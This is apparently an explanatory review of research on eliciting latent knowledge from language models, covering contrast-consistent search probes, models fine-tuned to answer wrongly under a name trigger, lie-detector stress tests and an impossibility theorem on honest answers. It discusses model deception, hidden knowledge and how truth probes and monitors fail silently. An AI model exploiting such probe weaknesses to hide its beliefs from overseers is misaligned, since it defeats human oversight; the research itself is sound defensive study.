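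This looks like an example of what Huben hypothesized, but a simpler explanation also fits. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the final answer, which doesn't require the model to represent Alice at all. The prompt is also a little unfair as a test of the method, because it includes the statement that everybody copies Alice, so a model that predicts text well should predict an answer that matches hers. Even so, a method for ELK should still work on such a prompt.

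The remaining experiment avoids the matching words. Alice sorts short texts by topic, and the prompt shows three worked examples. In the modified version, she labels an album correctly but deliberately mislabels two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The prompt states no opinion on the last text. Half of the texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were still accurate on the other topics, so they had not simply failed. This is the best evidence in the paper for Huben's idea, because the probe had to detect what Alice would say about a new case.

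It is also the narrowest result, since the clear effect appeared with one method on one model. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct answers about companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with either prompt. On plain T5, the CCS probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company at all, again with either prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues added the theorems and the controlled experiments to Huben's role-play hypothesis, and extended his argument. They suggest in the discussion post that a superintelligent AI might model an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. A list of known human viewpoints would not help to rule out that agent.

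Their closest attempt at a direct test of Huben's political characters failed. They built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for signs that CCS would pick up those beliefs. The probes were inaccurate and inconsistent, possibly because Chinchilla was too weak, there was a bug, or the hypothesis was wrong. Those polled became less confident in the hypothesis, but most still put the chance that it was right at 90 to 95%, and one put it at 75%.

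Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help implement alignment strategies, and 70% confident of the same for consistency-based unsupervised methods in general. These numbers come from a poll of five of the six authors, who had started out hoping to build a deception detector with CCS. They thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates. They said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated this, or found an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. They saw this as one of their main disagreements with Burns and colleagues, who in their view had given no evidence that CCS finds the model's knowledge rather than that of a simulated character who usually agrees with the labelers.

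## Has any later test separated what a model knows from what is true?

Huben's fourth objection was that Burns and colleagues scored CCS by how often its answers were correct, which measures latent knowledge only if the model knows exactly what is true. He understood why they did this, since nobody could measure latent knowledge directly and the research was meant to find a way. But he worried that a method tested only on factual questions might do worse on a question like "are you planning to kill us all".

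Suppose a model believes the right answer to 80 of 100 questions, while educated people would get 90 right. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly scores 80%, and a probe that tracks human opinion scores 90%, so choosing the more accurate probe would mean choosing the wrong one. Suppose a later model knows all 100 answers, but the people who write the answer key still get ten wrong. Against that key, the probe for human opinion scores 100% and the probe for the model's beliefs only 90%.

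Burns granted much of this in his companion post. He admitted that the paper did not separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. He also wrote that it did not show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that CCS could recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that was actively deceiving people. He thought the bottleneck for superhuman knowledge and for lying was a lack of good tests. He also guessed that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would call true and nothing more. If he was right, there was no separate belief for CCS to find in 2022.

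### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models whose output can differ from what they know. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 14 = 47 true and 23 + 14 = 37 false. In the sentiment dataset, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob is often right about reviews, so reversing his answers would not recover the truth.

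Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe. Five learned from correct labels, and the other two were CCS and the PCA-based method. In the most demanding test, they trained each probe on easy questions with Alice's name and applied it to hard questions with Bob's. This imitates ELK, where people can check only the easy answers.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. They then calculated

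performance gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUROC of 0.53, came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 came from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, supervised logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. CCS and PCA each recovered 54%, for an AUROC of about 0.71. This is the strongest evidence in favour of unsupervised probes, because they recovered more than half the gap on questions harder than any they had trained on.

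CCS and PCA also had an advantage over the supervised probes. In later layers, a supervised probe that did well on Alice's questions sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answers when his name appeared. CCS and PCA rarely did this, and their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones, which someone without labels for the hard questions couldn't measure directly. But CCS and PCA often did poorly on the easy questions too.

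The main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can train on questions nobody can answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on all the data, including such questions, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. They concluded that the two methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". CCS worked best when trained on easy, trusted examples, but people could have labelled those, and a supervised probe trained on them did better.

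CCS was also sensitive to wording. On the model Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt had the same format and none of it when the formats varied. When the varied prompts all ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, it recovered 52%. This fits Burns and colleagues' view that CCS works only if the model is evaluating whether the text is true as it processes it.

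The experiment separates what a model knows from what it outputs, but not from what is true. Mallen and colleagues trained the models to give correct answers under Alice's name, then scored the probes against correct answers. A probe for what Alice would say, or for what a well-informed human would think, could therefore score as well as a probe for the model's own belief. Bob's lies are also an easy kind to detect, since nothing in the training rewarded a model for hiding the truth from a probe.

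### Why probes and outputs disagree

Quirky models give wrong answers because researchers trained them to, so they don't show how often ordinary models output something other than what they know. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of GPT-2 XL's and GPT-J's outputs with that of supervised linear probes on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate in every case. On GPT-J, the difference was under 1 point for BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions from web searches, and over 20 points for CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowd workers.

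To test whether the model knew the answers and withheld them, Liu and colleagues compared how confident the output and the probe were on each question. Suppose the right answer is "no" and the output gives "yes" a probability of 95%. If the probe gives "no" 95%, the model appears to have hidden knowledge, and they label this "deception", though they make no claim about intentions. If the probe gives "no" only 55%, it still counts as correct, but its confidence is close to chance. They call this confabulation by the model. In other cases, one of the two is confidently right and the other is unsure.

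In most disagreements, either the probe or the model's output was uncertain. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Averaging the two predictions, with weights chosen on separate data, beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the outputs contained some correct information that the probes had missed.

Casper offered an explanation in a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*. The comparison is uneven because a probe is trained on many labelled examples of the task, while the model answers without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on science exam questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Casper said they had also tried fine-tuning with a contrast-consistency objective, like CCS's, instead of labels. He reported that the fine-tuned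 model again did better, but he gave no figures and the experiment isn't in the paper.

This is a good reason not to treat CCS's four-point gain as four points of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that some of the gain is hidden knowledge. CCS never sees labels during training, so it doesn't have quite the advantage that Casper described. Fine-tuning can also bring out what a model already knew, so better answers afterwards don't show that the knowledge was missing before. GPT-J's output on CREAK was at chance with the one prompt format that Liu and colleagues report. They thought better prompts probably existed, as Huben had suspected of the original baseline.

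### Characters and false beliefs

To separate what a model knows from what is true, researchers need false statements that the model believes. Several studies in 2026 came close to separating the two, mostly with supervised probes.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model to speak in character raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. The model could talk like Darwin while still representing the aether as false, which is encouraging for anyone who shares Huben's worry about role-play.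 But role-play still had some effect, since with all 15 characters, prompting the model to play the part lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the others.

Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment had a larger effect. It uses a narrow set of harmful examples, but the model then behaves badly much more widely. In a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way, falsehoods that denied atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. When challenged, this model defended false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned to play characters.

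These behavioural tests give evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the belief being true, but they agree only loosely with the probes. After a more thorough form of character training, the model defended its claims 62% of the time, but the probe's score rose by only 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested whether probes track only likelihood, using about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, including CCS probes. It ran them on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers sound likely. Among the probes that carried over well to other datasets, 94.6% tracked something more than likelihood. But in the comments, the post's author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what humans think is true, a distinction that ELK also requires.

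Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, got more discouraging results. They tested eight existing probes on answers that models had given while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who reject established facts. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods. The researchers also built three tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, broke a formatting instruction or contradicted a character's private belief, and every probe failed at least one of these tests.

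Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as whatever it consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, whether or not the answer is correct. This definition could have met Huben's objection, but they then discarded all the questions the assistant got wrong, which were the ones where belief and truth differed. They did so for a sensible reason, to test lies about things the model clearly knew.

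*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. One of its criteria is that a model believes a statement if it has learned in training to predict text that it could predict well only by treating the statement as true. Researchers could test Huben's objection directly by training a model to hold a false belief by this criterion, then checking whether the output of a CCS probe matches the belief or the truth.

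### Unsupervised probes on harder data

Work on unsupervised probes has meanwhile focused on whether they find the right answer under less favourable conditions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. The methods included easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe learns from labelled easy questions and is then used on hard ones. The new datasets had features more prominent than truth, unbalanced answers or questions with no correct answer.

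In one test, Canavan and colleagues had a model judge which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was right. They added a line in which a professor gave an answer that matched one of the two at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was more prominent in the model. They also tried a proposed fix that sorts contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, but it hardly helped CCS or PCA.

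Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each prompt contained a question about whether the statement was factually correct, but the results of almost every method, including CCS, matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. This failure is more natural than those in Farquhar and colleagues' Alice experiments. But it is not quite what Huben predicted, because sorting statements by political leaning is different from identifying a political character's beliefs.

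CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when all the solutions in the training data were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect. This surprised the researchers, because by the usual argument about normalisation, both kinds of imbalance should hurt performance.

For the questions with no correct answer, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores in the middle. They measured this by

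relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and μG and μP are their averages. If correct solutions score +1, incorrect ones −1 and all political claims 0, the result is 1. If the political claims are also split evenly between +1 and −1, it is 0.5. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false, which makes the last term of the formula large. According to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one prompting method ended up calling all the politically liberal answers correct.

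The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. First, they trained a probe on the CCS loss together with a supervised loss on easy comparisons of numbers. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy questions. Combinations of PCA probes avoided the political trap, but they failed on a similar test in which the prompt asked about sexual content and the probes detected toxic language.

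Huben's objection applies here too, since Canavan and colleagues scored everything against known answers. A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a politician's claim is correct, so a low score could result from the model's ignorance or the probe's failure. The researchers also warn that a method used to catch AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice could fail silently, because nobody would have the answers to check it against. A method could fail silently on Huben's question about killing everyone for the same reason.

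### What the impossibility theorem covers

The distinction between knowledge and truth is clearer in theory. Friedl and colleagues represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing what influences what. The network includes the agent's decisions and the reward it receives in training. One diagram describes the world as it is and another describes it as the agent believes it to be. A truthful answer is simply a correct one. The answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

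P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o)

where P is probability according to the agent's own diagram and o is what the agent observes. Their example is a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. His decision is honest but not truthful.

One of their theorems partly supports Burns and colleagues' way of scoring. If an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Measuring accuracy would then also measure honesty, but the models in the CCS experiments were far from meeting those conditions.

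The impossibility theorem is about training strategies, which consist of an objective, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. The objective can depend only on things the developers can observe. If whoever evaluates the answers is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, an agent that reports honestly and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can earn the same reward, as in Christiano and colleagues' original argument, so the strategy may produce either. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that maximises its reward will repeat those mistakes instead of answering honestly.

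The impossibility result assumes that the strategy doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform equally well in training. Real training might favour the honest one, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out AIs whose concepts people don't share.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that read activations, and the researchers leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. But a similar ambiguity arises when people use labels to choose a probe. If the labels are correct wherever people can check them, a probe for the model's beliefs and a probe for the evaluator's opinion may fit the labels equally well.
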